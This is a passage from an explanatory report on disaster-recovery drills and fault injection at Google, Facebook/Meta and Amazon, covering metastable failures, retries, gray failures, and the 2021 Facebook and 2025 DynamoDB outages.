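Krishnan advises companies not to use the annual drill for routine faults. Recovering from the loss of a data centre might involve redirecting its traffic and then moving many services elsewhere in a particular order. If one basic service fails to move, such as the directory that translates names into network addresses, the whole recovery can stall. Engineers can test that service all year, so the annual drill can concentrate on complicated scenarios and on the links between teams, which nobody tests in ordinary work.

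### What the earthquake exposed

The testing team simulated the earthquake by shutting down a Bay Area data centre that housed many of Google's internal systems. Several services ran only there, and some teams moved theirs to their own workstations to keep them running. But the earthquake was supposed to have struck near the headquarters in Mountain View, so the testers disconnected that campus too, and the services on the workstations became unreachable. Losing the data centre had also disrupted the authentication systems, which check who is logging in, and locked most teams out of their workstations. The engineers could not work, so they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

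With Mountain View cut off, Google's other offices had to respond to urgent alerts around the clock. They had the expertise, but sending the alerts to them required changing a setting, which depended on a system that the outage had affected. The company's system for approving internal business requests moved successfully to another site but was useless there, because all the essential approvers were in Mountain View, as were the only people who could appoint replacements.

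In each case, recovery depended on something the disaster had removed. Testing one service at a time would probably have missed this. The offices abroad had trained staff and the approvals system could move between sites, so each would have passed its own test.

Google also had a documented emergency communications plan, which told staff to gather on a shared conference line. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the plan and called the right line. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40 callers. On another call, somebody put the line on hold, everyone else had to listen to the music, and nobody could remove the caller. The first exercise could not have revealed the 40-caller limit, which is a good reason to repeat a drill after fixing the problems it exposed.

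In another test, the organisers simulated a long power cut at a data centre. The site had to run on its generators, so its staff needed to buy a lot of diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. Instead they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure sum on his personal credit card.

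Krishnan has described other surprises from the drills. When engineers brought down a network in São Paulo, they also broke Google's links in Mexico, because of a dependency that nobody had known about. After they turned off a data centre, many of its machines would not come back online. They took a night and a day to discover that the site had run out of the temporary network addresses that machines request when they start. In another exercise, the organisers shut down the facility that housed the system for sending urgent messages to engineers' pagers. Thousands of messages piled up and all arrived at once when the test ended, and nobody could tell the real alerts from the drill's.

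Google's later advice on disasters addresses several of these problems. *Disaster Planning*, by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues, tells companies to keep up-to-date copies of their response plans where staff can reach them during a disaster. It recommends having more than one route into the network's control plane and deciding emergency access rights in advance. It also suggests limiting how long one engineer struggles with an incident before calling for help, with 15 minutes as a starting point.

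### How Google limits the harm from a drill

Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Engineers from several specialities review every test beforehand, and every test needs a plan for reversing it. When Google blocked a database as a test, flawed rollback procedures lengthened the outage. According to Google's *Emergency Response*, the company now requires thorough testing of these procedures before such large tests.

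Engineers can run an untried test first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, which limits the damage but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

Two teams run the event. A technical team designs the major tests, reviews those that other teams write, and causes the larger outages itself. A coordinating team schedules the tests so that they do not conflict. Members of both teams staff a command centre, where they monitor every test in progress and experts step in to reverse a test or repair what it has broken. A storyteller in the command centre invents and narrates the disaster, which one year was a zombie attack.

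Google also excuses a service from a test if its engineers already know it would fail. Krishnan describes such a service as having failed in advance, and sees no point in causing an outage to confirm a known weakness. But a team that is sure its service would survive still has to go through the test.

Netflix's Monocle also skips dependencies expected to fail, and the exemptions have the same drawback at both companies. But Google at least counts the exempt service as having failed.

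After a drill, the organisers spend a couple of weeks turning everyone's notes into a list of repairs. Staff file a report for everything that broke, including procedures. Krishnan has estimated that testing hundreds of services produces about a thousand issues, and that 80 to 85 per cent are easy to close once the right people have the information. The best predictor of whether a department would cooperate was how it had dealt with past failures. Departments that had investigated causes joined eagerly, while those that had looked for someone to blame were reluctant.

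### Facebook's Project Storm

In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy knocked out many data centres on the US East Coast, some for long periods. Facebook's two sites there, in North Carolina and Virginia, were far from the worst damage and kept running. According to *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers* (Sverdlik, 2016), the company's engineers began to wonder what would happen if they lost a whole site. They set up a team called Project Storm and started shutting down entire data centres as a drill.

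Jay Parikh, then Facebook's head of engineering and infrastructure, said the first couple of drills did not go well, though users noticed nothing. Traffic moved chaotically between the remaining sites. Parikh showed an audience a graph of the traffic and joked that an engineer who saw it would suspect bad data, a broken control system or their own incompetence. The team also learned that bringing a data centre back takes much longer than taking it down. It wrote every step for both into a runbook and timed each task in every drill to find where it could save time.

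Parikh insisted on running drills as planned, even during a product launch, because otherwise nobody would know how the product would behave if a data centre failed then. AWS's safety lever is based on the opposite judgment, since it lets a customer block all experiments during a launch. Facebook's policy makes sense only for a company that already drills often, because an untested system is likely to fail and a launch is a bad time for a failure.

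### How Maelstrom empties a data centre

Facebook built a system named Maelstrom to carry out runbooks, mainly to drain a data centre, which means moving its traffic out in a planned order. The order matters because a data centre may hold a cache of recent results and receive notices of which results are out of date. If engineers redirect the notices before they redirect the users, the users will see old data (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, *Maelstrom*, 2018). Different kinds of traffic also need different treatment.

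| Kind of traffic | Facebook's example | How Maelstrom drains it | Time in recent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that any server can answer | Web pages | Sends new requests to other data centres | 10 minutes |
| Sessions tied to one machine | Messaging | Redirects new sessions, then closes the old ones so that users reconnect elsewhere | 3 minutes, then 61 |
| Updates to copies of data | A storage system's copies | Sends readers to other copies, then stops the updates | 3 minutes |
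| Requests that need the main copy of some data | A storage system's main copies | Makes a copy in another data centre the main one | 18 minutes |

A Maelstrom runbook is a list of tasks and the dependencies between them. Engineers create a task by filling in a template, such as "shift traffic" or "restart jobs". Maelstrom starts a task only when every task it depends on is complete, and runs independent tasks at the same time. Each task can also have conditions that must hold before it starts and others that must hold before it counts as finished.

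For the messaging service, the runbook works as follows:

1. Maelstrom checks that the service is healthy, then directs all new sessions to other data centres.
2. It confirms that no new sessions are arriving. The first task is now complete.
3. It waits until the number of remaining sessions has fallen below a set level, so that closing them will disturb fewer people.
4. It restarts the service's programs in the data centre a few at a time, which disconnects the remaining users and makes them reconnect elsewhere. Opening a session takes a lot of computing, so reconnecting everybody at once could overload the other sites.

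Each service has its own runbook, and Facebook combines these into an evacuation runbook for each data centre. The runbook for draining all user-facing traffic from one data centre had 79 tasks and 109 dependencies. Only eight tasks were on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines how long the operation takes. Veeraraghavan and colleagues attribute the short path to four years of removing dependencies that were not worth the delay.

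Maelstrom usually moves traffic in several steps. Suppose a company has five data centres with equal traffic and spare capacity. Emptying one adds 25 per cent to the load on each of the others. Doing this in five equal steps adds 5 percentage points at a time, which gives the caches at the other sites time to fill with the results that the redirected users need. Maelstrom bases its initial step size and the wait between steps on earlier drains, then speeds up or slows down according to each service's health to keep every data centre within its limits.

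If a condition is not met, Maelstrom stops starting new tasks and waits for a person. It also compares each task's duration with the 75th percentile of earlier runs, the time within which three-quarters of them finished, and alerts an operator if the task seems to be stuck. The rule presumably allows some margin, because drains stall only once in several dozen tests, while a strict cutoff would flag about a quarter of normal runs, or roughly 20 of the 79 tasks in a single evacuation.

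### Drain tests and storm tests

Facebook tests its runbooks in two ways. Several times a week it runs a drain test, in which Maelstrom moves users' requests and internal traffic out of the data centre that has gone longest without a test. These tests take place at different times of day, including peak hours, and users should not notice them. Every quarter Facebook runs a storm test, in which Maelstrom also moves all calls between services, stops data replication and uses network rules to isolate the site.

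A drain test leaves the emptied data centre running and connected, as Netflix's regional exercise does, so a service elsewhere can keep relying on something in that data centre without anyone noticing. A storm test cuts the connection and exposes the dependency. Drain tests have the advantage of being run more often, which matters because Facebook's software changes constantly. Before the regular tests began, its engineers often met delays in real emergencies because their tools had not kept up.

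The first drain tests covered only web servers, but they took more than ten hours, with many interruptions as engineers discovered dependencies or caused problems for users. A year later Facebook added photo sharing and messaging to the tests. By 2018 Maelstrom was draining hundreds of services and could move all user-facing traffic out of any data centre in less than 40 minutes. Moving all traffic, including that of internal systems, took 110 minutes. Veeraraghavan and colleagues estimate that these moves would have taken more than six times as long, or about four and a half hours for user-facing traffic, if Maelstrom had drained the services one at a time. Bringing all the traffic back took two hours, because a single site with empty caches had to take on load that several others had shared.

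Facebook used the same runbooks for real emergencies. In four years Maelstrom helped handle more than 100 disasters. Since the company lost a data centre only a few times a year, most of these must have been smaller, such as software errors confined to one site. In the worst network incident that Veeraraghavan and colleagues describe, cut fibre-optic cables removed more than 85 per cent of the capacity connecting a data centre to the rest of Facebook. Maelstrom moved most user-facing traffic out in about 17 minutes and everything in about an hour and a half. Repairing the cables took several hours.

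Draining also helps before anyone knows what is wrong. In one incident, a settings change crashed every copy of a search program in one data centre. Facebook detected the problem in two minutes and moved the traffic away in another seven, while engineers needed 20 minutes to find the cause. Veeraraghavan and colleagues calculate that draining shortened the disruption by about 60 per cent, which fits a comparison of the nine minutes for detection and draining with the 22 for detection and diagnosis. The saving was probably larger, because engineers would also have needed time to undo the change.

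Moving traffic can spread a failure if the traffic itself is the cause. Malformed requests that crash one data centre will crash the next one too, much as Microsoft's management software carried the leap-day bug to healthy servers. Maelstrom therefore moves a small amount of traffic first and checks the health of the receiving sites before it moves more. Those sites also need enough spare capacity, which Facebook verifies in its storm tests.

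In a real disaster, operators can go faster than in a test by skipping some conditions or ignoring dependencies that protect performance but not correctness. For example, if a data centre loses its network, an operator may move all its users in one step and accept the strain on caches elsewhere. Routine tests do not cover this faster procedure, although Facebook sometimes breaks such dependencies on purpose to measure the effect. Maelstrom records each skipped condition so that engineers can review it afterwards. Facebook originally hoped to take people out of the process, but instead built Maelstrom to help operators make decisions.

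### A scheduler that stopped its own records

A drain test runs without human help unless something goes wrong, so it gives engineers little practice. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Meta, Facebook's parent company, that required both automation and practised engineers.

Meta runs its services in containers, which a control plane named Twine starts and stops. Each cluster of machines has its own scheduler, which decides what runs where and keeps its records in a small, replicated store named Zelos. Because the scheduler and the store also run in containers, Meta has a separate set of higher-level schedulers to manage them. But by mistake, a cluster scheduler was managing one of the stores that the schedulers themselves needed.

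Then Meta released a version of the scheduler with a bug that made it stop running jobs. One of those jobs was the store, and without it the scheduler failed as well. Engineers would normally have gone back to the previous version, but that required a working scheduler.

Meta releases changes in stages, so the bug had reached only one data centre. Engineers moved traffic away from it, and most users experienced only a short outage. To restart the scheduler, they used Belljar, a set of tools that can start containers without one. They worked out which machines had been running the scheduler, put the right version on one of them and started it in a recovery container, with settings that turned off the faulty code. The scheduler took control of the cluster again and restarted the jobs. The engineers could then restore the earlier version in the usual way, shut down the recovery container and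 bring the users back. Afterwards they moved the store to a higher-level scheduler.

Lopreiato and colleagues believe the incident would have been substantially worse if Meta had not built and tested the recovery tools in advance. They do not say how long recovery took, and there is no similar incident without the tools for comparison, but their argument is strong because the normal way to undo the change no longer worked. The staged release and the drain also helped by limiting the outage to one site and giving engineers time to think. In October 2021, Meta had no healthy site to move users to, because a network failure had disconnected all its data centres.

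Meta has tools that check for circular dependencies of this kind, but they missed this one. Drain tests would not have exposed it either, because moving users away leaves the scheduler and its store running. To find it, engineers would have had to stop the store on purpose or restart a cluster's control plane from scratch.

Major outages are so rare that most Meta engineers hardly ever use tools like Belljar, and people who have not practised with a tool may use it badly under stress. Meta therefore requires its teams to rehearse recovery with Belljar regularly.

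### Weekly game days at Amazon

Amazon still runs game days for the whole organisation, but some teams now also hold much smaller ones. In 2025 AWS described how the team behind its Fault Injection Service rehearses every week and before each new feature. An author writes a plan that includes the fault, the alarms it should cause, the relevant runbooks and a measure of success, such as ending the problem within 15 minutes. A runner, who may be the same person, injects the fault and takes notes. An operator, who has not seen the plan, receives the alerts and tries to solve the problem as if it were real. If a manager is needed, the one actually on duty gets the call.

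The team has found runbooks with incorrect commands, missing steps and references to logs no longer in use. Repeated practice and better runbooks cut trainees' response times from hours to minutes. Operators' confidence rose by an average of 2.7 points on a ten-point scale. These are the team's own figures, and the confidence scores measure how prepared people feel, not how well they perform. The team works in a system built to resemble the live one, which is much safer but less realistic than Robbins's method of cutting the power to a real facility.

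Amazon is injecting far more faults automatically. AWS ran 733 experiments with its fault injection service to prepare for Amazon's annual Prime Day sale in 2024. It ran more than 6,800 for the 2025 sale, according to AWS (2025), partly because engineers had added them to the automatic process for releasing software. Google encourages its cloud customers to run experiments too, and InfoQ (2025) describes some of its recipes for specific failure scenarios. Such experiments show whether software copes with failures, but like Facebook's drain tests, they give staff no practice in handling them.

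Even a drill that does involve staff may not prepare them for a real disaster. John Allspaw, who ran game days at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2011), that they do not really reproduce the mental load of an unfamiliar failure, such as a recent large outage at Amazon. He asked whether exercises unconnected to any particular system could train people to make sense of something they had never seen, and pointed to research on this at Lund University in Sweden. The weekly game days at AWS are closer to a real incident than a drill whose plan everyone knows, because the operator has to work out what has broken. But the person planning the exercise can only choose faults that somebody has already thought of, and the operator knows that it is a game day.

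## What the experiments showed about automation under partial failure

Engineers add timeouts, retries, fallbacks and failover to keep a system running when part of it breaks. Experiments and drills at Netflix and Facebook uncovered cases in which these protections did not help or caused damage themselves. Researchers who studied outages at other companies found similar problems on a larger scale. The Netflix and Facebook papers describe a few cases in detail but do not count the experiments in which everything worked, so they are better evidence of how recovery software goes wrong than of how often it does.

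### Timeouts that conflict with other settings

Netflix engineers often put two time limits on the same call, one in the client that makes it and one in the Hystrix command around the client. Monocle, the program that generates Netflix's automatic experiments, flagged one such pair, with limits of 1,000 milliseconds for the command and 4,000 for the client. Suppose the client's limit allows four attempts of 1,000 milliseconds each. The command switches to its fallback just as the first attempt times out, so the three retries cannot help the customer. If the client makes them anyway, they add load to a service that may already be struggling.

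According to the 2019 ChAP paper, Monocle warns engineers to review the settings when a call's outer time limit is shorter than its inner attempts combined, though this mismatch may be acceptable for a non-critical call. They can fix it by lengthening the outer limit or allowing fewer attempts.

An experiment at Netflix exposed a conflict between a timeout and the size of a thread pool, which is harder to see. The experiment added about 900 milliseconds to the calls made through one Hystrix command. The delay was shorter than the timeout, so each call would have succeeded on its own. But a command has only ten threads by default. A server that makes 100 calls a second, each taking 20 milliseconds, normally keeps two threads busy. With the delay, each call takes 920 milliseconds, and the server would need 92 threads. Ten threads can complete only about 11 calls a second, so Hystrix rejects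 most of the calls and uses the fallback.

In the Netflix experiment, refused calls rose sharply in the canary group. Hystrix then stopped calling the slow service for a while and gave every caller the fallback, including callers whose requests the service could still have answered.

The timeout was much longer than the response time that 99 per cent of calls normally achieved, so the solution was to shorten it. In the example, a timeout of 80 milliseconds would limit the calls to about eight threads at a time. Customers whose calls are slow would still get the fallback, but sooner, and threads would be free for the other calls. The timeout cannot be too short, though, because setting it at exactly the 99 per cent mark would make one call in a hundred fail on an ordinary day.

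They could also have enlarged the pool, but the limit on its size protects the caller. Basiri and colleagues describe a failure at Netflix in which a caller had no such limit. As an overloaded server took longer and longer to reply, the caller's queue of outgoing requests grew until it used so much memory that the caller failed too.

### Optional services that turned out to be essential

Monocle's experiments also showed that some services were more important to the business than their owners had intended. The ChAP paper does not give the names or number of these services.

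A fallback can run without error and still return something the rest of the system cannot use, so a service whose callers have a fallback may not be optional, even if its owner thinks it is. Suppose a recommendation service fails and the fallback returns an empty list. If the program that draws the customer's screen requires at least one title in every list, the screen will not load. Monitoring will record a successful fallback in one place and what looks like an unrelated error in another.

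Monocle checks whether a fallback has worked before, and the fallbacks in these experiments had presumably passed that check. A record of successful fallbacks is therefore weak evidence that customers can do without a service. To find out, engineers have to remove the service for some customers and see whether they can still watch.

Facebook's engineers sent questionnaires to teams and analysed logs and traces of requests to learn which services depended on which. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that drain tests, in which Facebook moves traffic out of a data centre, identified dependencies more reliably than logs and traces. A trace can show that a web page calls a certain service, but not whether the page would work without it.

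Once an experiment has shown that a service is essential, its owners can write a better fallback or accept that no adequate substitute exists. If they accept that, they need to give the service more spare capacity and treat its alerts as urgent.

### Retries that multiply

Suppose a customer's app, the gateway that receives its requests, and the service behind the gateway each try a call up to four times. If the database behind them is down, the app tries four times, the gateway makes four requests to the service for each of those tries, and the service tries the database four times for each request from the gateway. One button press can then send the database 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

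On an ordinary day, the same settings do almost no harm. If 1 per cent of attempts fail independently, allowing four attempts cuts the failure rate to one in 100 million, and the retries add only about 1 per cent to the database's load. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains on his blog that retries lower the daily error rate but can turn a small outage into a surge of repeated requests. A team that judges its retries by the daily error rate will conclude that they work.

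The simplest repair is to let only one layer retry, which limits the database to four requests instead of 64. Another is a retry budget, which limits how many extra calls each layer can make. If each layer may add no more than 10 per cent to its calls by retrying, three layers add at most 33 per cent (1.1³ = 1.33). Waiting longer between attempts helps in a short outage, because the fault may be over before the next attempt, but in a long outage each customer's request still produces the full number of attempts, only later.

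Netflix's FIT tool makes individual calls fail. Its errors add no load to the called service, so engineers who use it to test retries need to count the attempts that callers make.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A network fault halves its capacity for a minute, and requests queue up until each one waits longer than the callers' timeout. The callers send each request up to four times in all, so 2,800 requests a second arrive. When the network recovers, the service can handle 1,000 requests a second again, but it uses that capacity on requests that have already timed out. No reply arrives in time, so the callers keep retrying and the overload continues.

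Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, named this pattern and gave it a common framework, using examples from Facebook. They call a system stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload without help. In the example, the limit is 250 new requests a second, because four attempts at each add up to 1,000. Between 250 and 1,000, the system is vulnerable. It works normally, but a trigger such as the network fault can push it into a failure that sustains itself.

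Companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because they are cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests, the system can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can handle. The cache may then never refill, because the database's replies arrive too late for the callers to store them.

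Huang, Magnusson and colleagues added a case from Twitter in which the feedback loop ran through garbage collection, the process that frees memory a program no longer needs. An overloaded program holds more unfinished requests in memory, spends more processor time clearing memory, and so finishes fewer requests. They also reproduced several kinds of metastable failure in three test applications. Whether a vulnerable system failed depended on how close it was to its limit and on the trigger's size and duration. A fault that is harmless under light load can therefore cause a lasting failure when the system is busier.

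To find out how common these failures are, the team searched public incident reports for signs of a temporary trigger and a loop that continued after the trigger ended. They searched more than 600 reports, according to a slide presentation by Huang (2022), and found 21 metastable failures. The Twitter case brought the total to 22, at 11 organisations.

| Incident | Trigger | What kept it going | How engineers ended it | Hours |
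|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud servers and databases, April 2011 | Change to network settings | Retries | Undid the change, dropped requests, added capacity | 66.7 |
| Continuous-integration service CircleCI, July 2015 | Surge of load | Programs competing for the same resource | Dropped requests | 18.3 |
| Google's cloud servers, October 2019 | Software bug | Retries | Dropped requests, restarted machines, added capacity | 21.5 |
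| IBM's cloud, June 2021 | Software bug | Retries | Dropped requests, changed policies, fixed the bug | 73.5 |

Retries helped sustain the failure in 12 of the 21 public cases. Those 21 cases are only about 3.5 per cent of the reports. The true share is probably higher, because many reports give too little detail to identify a loop, although the team relied on its own judgement and marked some of the 21 as only plausible. Metastable failures make up a larger share of the worst outages, including at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Metastable failures most often lasted between four and ten hours.

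About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty setting or a hidden bug. Reversing the error is not enough once the loop has started. In more than 55 per cent of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, usually by refusing some requests. In the example with 700 requests a second, they would have to refuse almost two-thirds of new requests until the queue cleared, then readmit customers gradually. When servers are short of capacity, some Facebook systems can instead do less work for each request, for example by ranking results with a simpler method.

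Brooker welcomes the attention to the problem but thinks Bronson and colleagues overstate its novelty, since control engineers and researchers in health care and operations research have long known of similar effects. Bronson and colleagues say that nobody has a systematic way to build systems that resist metastable failures not yet seen. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues propose predicting when a service is vulnerable, starting with mathematical models of queues, then adding simulations, and then using programs that imitate the real service. Engineers can use a model to study overloads that would be too dangerous to cause on a live system, although its predictions depend on how well it represents the live system's retries and queues.

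### Recovery that does damage

Recovery can also cause disruption. In one real incident, a network fault cut off a Facebook data centre, and engineers used Maelstrom, the company's tool for moving traffic between sites, to stop copying data to the storage servers there. That went smoothly, but when they turned copying back on, the storage system pulled data from other data centres at more than ten times its normal rate to catch up as quickly as possible. This filled the network between and inside data centres, so other critical services could not move data between regions and users' requests slowed down.

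Facebook plans for its network to run at no more than 75 per cent of capacity in normal times. If a service that normally uses 3 per cent of capacity suddenly uses 30 per cent, it can exhaust the reserve by itself. The amount of data to copy also grows with the length of the interruption, so a short test may not reveal the problem.

Facebook responded by limiting each service's network use and taking network use into account when restoring several services at once. The limits slow recovery, so the copies at the affected site stay out of date for longer. If copying has been off for six hours and resumes at ten times the normal rate, one-tenth of the copying handles new changes and the rest clears the backlog in 40 minutes. At three times the normal rate, clearing it takes three hours.

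In a drain test, Facebook found a second kind of damage, caused by doing steps in the wrong order. A web service calls a backend service for data, so engineers should move web traffic out of a data centre before stopping the backend there, and restore the backend before web traffic returns. Nobody had recorded this dependency. At minute 55 of the test, web traffic began to return while the backend was still out of use. The web service kept calling the backend, and errors rose in proportion to the traffic. The errors ended only when an operator restored the backend at minute 375.

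Facebook added the dependency to the runbook, the list of steps that Maelstrom follows, and improved its monitoring of the errors. Automatic tests already checked that every runbook restored whatever it had drained and contained no circular dependencies. Such tests can find contradictions between recorded steps but not omissions. The drain test revealed the missing dependency, but it also caused five hours of errors when it was supposed to have no noticeable effect.

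### Health checks that misjudge a server

Before software can move work away from a broken server, it has to detect the fault. Load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, usually send each server a small test request every few seconds. A server whose disk has become very slow may answer the test immediately, because the answer does not require the disk, while customers' requests time out.

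In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues describe "gray failures" in Microsoft's cloud, in which a component malfunctions but doesn't stop completely. According to a blog summary of the paper, examples include severe slowdowns, random loss of network packets, unreliable disk access and shortages of memory or capacity. They argue that the key feature is "differential observability", meaning that a failure affects the programs that use a component but the software that monitors it doesn't detect the problem.

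Even a few slow servers can affect many customers. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 servers are slow and that each web page needs answers from 50 servers chosen at random. About 40 per cent of pages (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) will wait for at least one slow server.

Huang, Guo and colleagues believe, based on experience at Microsoft, that faults like these cause most of the major breakdowns in cloud services. A Microsoft engineer and one of the original authors made the same claim seven years later in a conference talk, *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024). As a remedy, the 2017 paper proposes narrowing the gap between what different components observe. For example, a load balancer could use the results of customers' real requests as well as its own tests.

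A health check can also make the opposite mistake and remove a server that is only busy. Suppose five servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share 420, or 84 each. If a brief problem makes one server answer its health check too late, the check removes it, and the other four receive 105 requests a second each, which is more than they can handle. When another answers late and is removed, the remaining three receive 140 each, and soon no server is left. *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, a set of university course slides, calls this a "killer health check".

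Huang, Magnusson and colleagues list a surge of load and a network disruption as the triggers of Amazon's DynamoDB failure in September 2015. They attribute its persistence to retries and "cascading server demotion". To end it, engineers paused some operations and added capacity.

A health check with a shorter time limit finds more slow servers but also removes more busy ones, so engineers cannot fix both problems by adjusting the limit. Comparing servers with one another works better. If one server is slow because of a faulty disk while its neighbours are fast, removing it is safe. If all the servers are slow, the cause is probably overload, and removing any of them makes it worse. Limiting how many servers the software may remove at once also helps. On leap day in 2012, such a limit stopped Microsoft's management software from condemning more healthy machines.

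Engineers can test both cases by injecting delays. To imitate a gray failure, they need to delay a server's replies to customers but not its replies to the health check. If they delay both, the load balancer will probably remove the server, and the experiment will test only the easier case.

### Mistakes in the code that handles errors

All these protections depend on code that runs only when something goes wrong. Yuan and colleagues studied catastrophic failures in five data systems and traced 92 per cent of them to mistakes in such code. In 35 per cent of the failures, the mistake was trivial, such as an empty handler. In another 23 per cent, the handler was so wrong that running each of its lines once in a test, or reading it carefully, would have exposed the fault.

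Developers had already tested the five systems with tools that inject errors at random. But most of the failures needed more than one event, and in 88 per cent of those the order of events mattered, so random injection had little chance of finding them. Yuan and colleagues recommend injecting network errors while the system is handling other events, because 24 per cent of the failures involved a machine that the others could not reach.

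Automatic recovery produces some of the events that trigger failures. Starting a service was one of the events needed to trigger 58 per cent of the failures studied, and adding a machine to a running system was one of those needed in 15 per cent. An auto-scaling group does both when it replaces a dead server. A test that kills a server and checks only that the replacement appears will miss a failure that begins when the replacement starts to exchange data with the other servers.

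Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a program that checks source code for the trivial mistakes without running it. They ran it on nine widely used systems and found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice. Developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these 500 when the paper appeared. Aspirator would have caught more than 30 per cent of the catastrophic failures in the study before release. It cannot check whether an error handler that looks complete does the right thing, which still has to be tested by triggering the error.

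### Why Facebook kept people in its disaster response

By 2018 Facebook's engineers had given up their original hope of removing people from disaster response. Veeraraghavan and colleagues write that it was "prohibitively difficult" to put operators' analysis and judgement into software without making the software enormously complex.

Operators can respond to a faulty release in several ways, and the best choice depends on facts that are often uncertain in the first few minutes. They can move traffic to another data centre, but that spreads the failure if the traffic itself is the cause. They can return to the previous version, which is sometimes quicker than moving traffic, but the old version may not work with data or programs that have changed since. They can also keep the new version and correct it, but users must wait while they find the cause and write and test a repair.

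Facebook therefore automated the steps and left the decisions to people. Maelstrom shows operators the state of every task so they can stop or skip one.

Operators also need a way to work if Maelstrom itself is damaged. Facebook runs copies of it in several data centres and keeps a minimal version that engineers can build and run on an ordinary development server. Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that combining software with operators was simpler and more reliable than their attempts to automate everything, and led to far fewer mistakes than doing every step by hand. They give no figures for either comparison.

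## What fault injection has missed, and the evidence that it works

Facebook had been shutting down whole data centres as a drill for years when it lost contact with all of them at once on 4 October 2021. Amazon and Netflix also inject faults routinely, and both have had failures that their experiments did not predict. Such an outage is evidence against the method mainly if no feasible experiment could have exposed the cause. But after any outage, engineers can easily think of an experiment that would have exposed it, so it also matters whether anyone had a reason to run that experiment beforehand.

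### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's backbone is tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable linking its data centres to each other and to smaller facilities that connect with the public internet. A request from a phone reaches the nearest small facility and crosses the backbone to a data centre. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the backbone's available capacity, and it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook has a tool that is supposed to stop dangerous commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

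A safeguard then made things worse. The small facilities house Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numeric addresses. If a DNS server cannot reach the data centres, it stops announcing its address to the rest of the internet, because its connection is probably faulty. This is sensible when one facility has a bad link and the others can still answer. On 4 October every facility lost contact at the same time, so all the DNS servers stopped announcing their addresses and nobody could reach them, although they were still running.

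Many of the tools engineers use to investigate outages needed DNS, so they stopped working too. Remote access to the data centres also failed, including the separate network meant for such cases, so Facebook had to send people to the buildings. They lost more time because the sites are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even in person. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours.

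Facebook's storm drills had taken services, data centres and whole regions offline, but never the backbone. A live test of that would have caused the same outage, but smaller tests were feasible. Engineers could have tested, without connecting to the live network, whether the checking tool refused a command to disconnect everything. They could have simulated the DNS rule with every facility cut off. They could also have asked staff to restart one isolated data centre without DNS or remote access, which would probably have shown how long it takes to get in. Google's earthquake drill had exposed the same kind of problem years earlier, when engineers could not log in to the machines they needed for the recovery.

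Nobody outside Facebook can judge whether a test of the checking tool would have triggered the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add to its post.

The storm drills did help with recovery. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything on at once could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches. Staff had practised adding load gradually, and the services came back without another system-wide failure. Facebook credits the drills for this, which is reasonable because a drill that takes a whole data centre offline also includes bringing it back.

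### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's DynamoDB database service relies on hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software constantly updates so that requests reach working load balancers. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the load balancers for each endpoint, the name at which customers reach the service. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, running independently in three availability zones so that updates continue if one fails. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two of the copies interfered with each other on the night of 19 October.

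1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began updating endpoints. It met unusually long delays and kept retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. B took one of the latest and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
3. A reached the main endpoint for the Northern Virginia region and replaced B's plan with its own, which was now very old. It did not repeat its check.
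4. B ran a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. A's plan was among them, and deleting it removed every address from the main endpoint.
5. The empty record left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

For almost three hours, customers and other Amazon services could not open new connections to DynamoDB in that region. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, as were parts of Amazon's video and music streaming, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

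A test that killed one Enactor would have passed, because the other two would have carried on. To expose the bug, an engineer would have had to pause an Enactor after its check, let another one finish, and release the paused one just before the clean-up. This is feasible on a test copy with one made-up endpoint. But a random delay would rarely end at the right moment, and lineage-driven fault injection, which ignores the order in which messages arrive, could miss the bug too. The best chance of exposing it was for someone to read the code, notice the gap between the check and the update, and aim a pause at it, though by then the experiment would have added little.

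The recovery caused more disruption than the empty record. Amazon's virtual machines run on physical servers. Management software holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but servers without a lease could not accept new ones. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25am, the software tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, one that continues after its trigger has gone. Amazon had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines. Every server had a lease by 5:28am.

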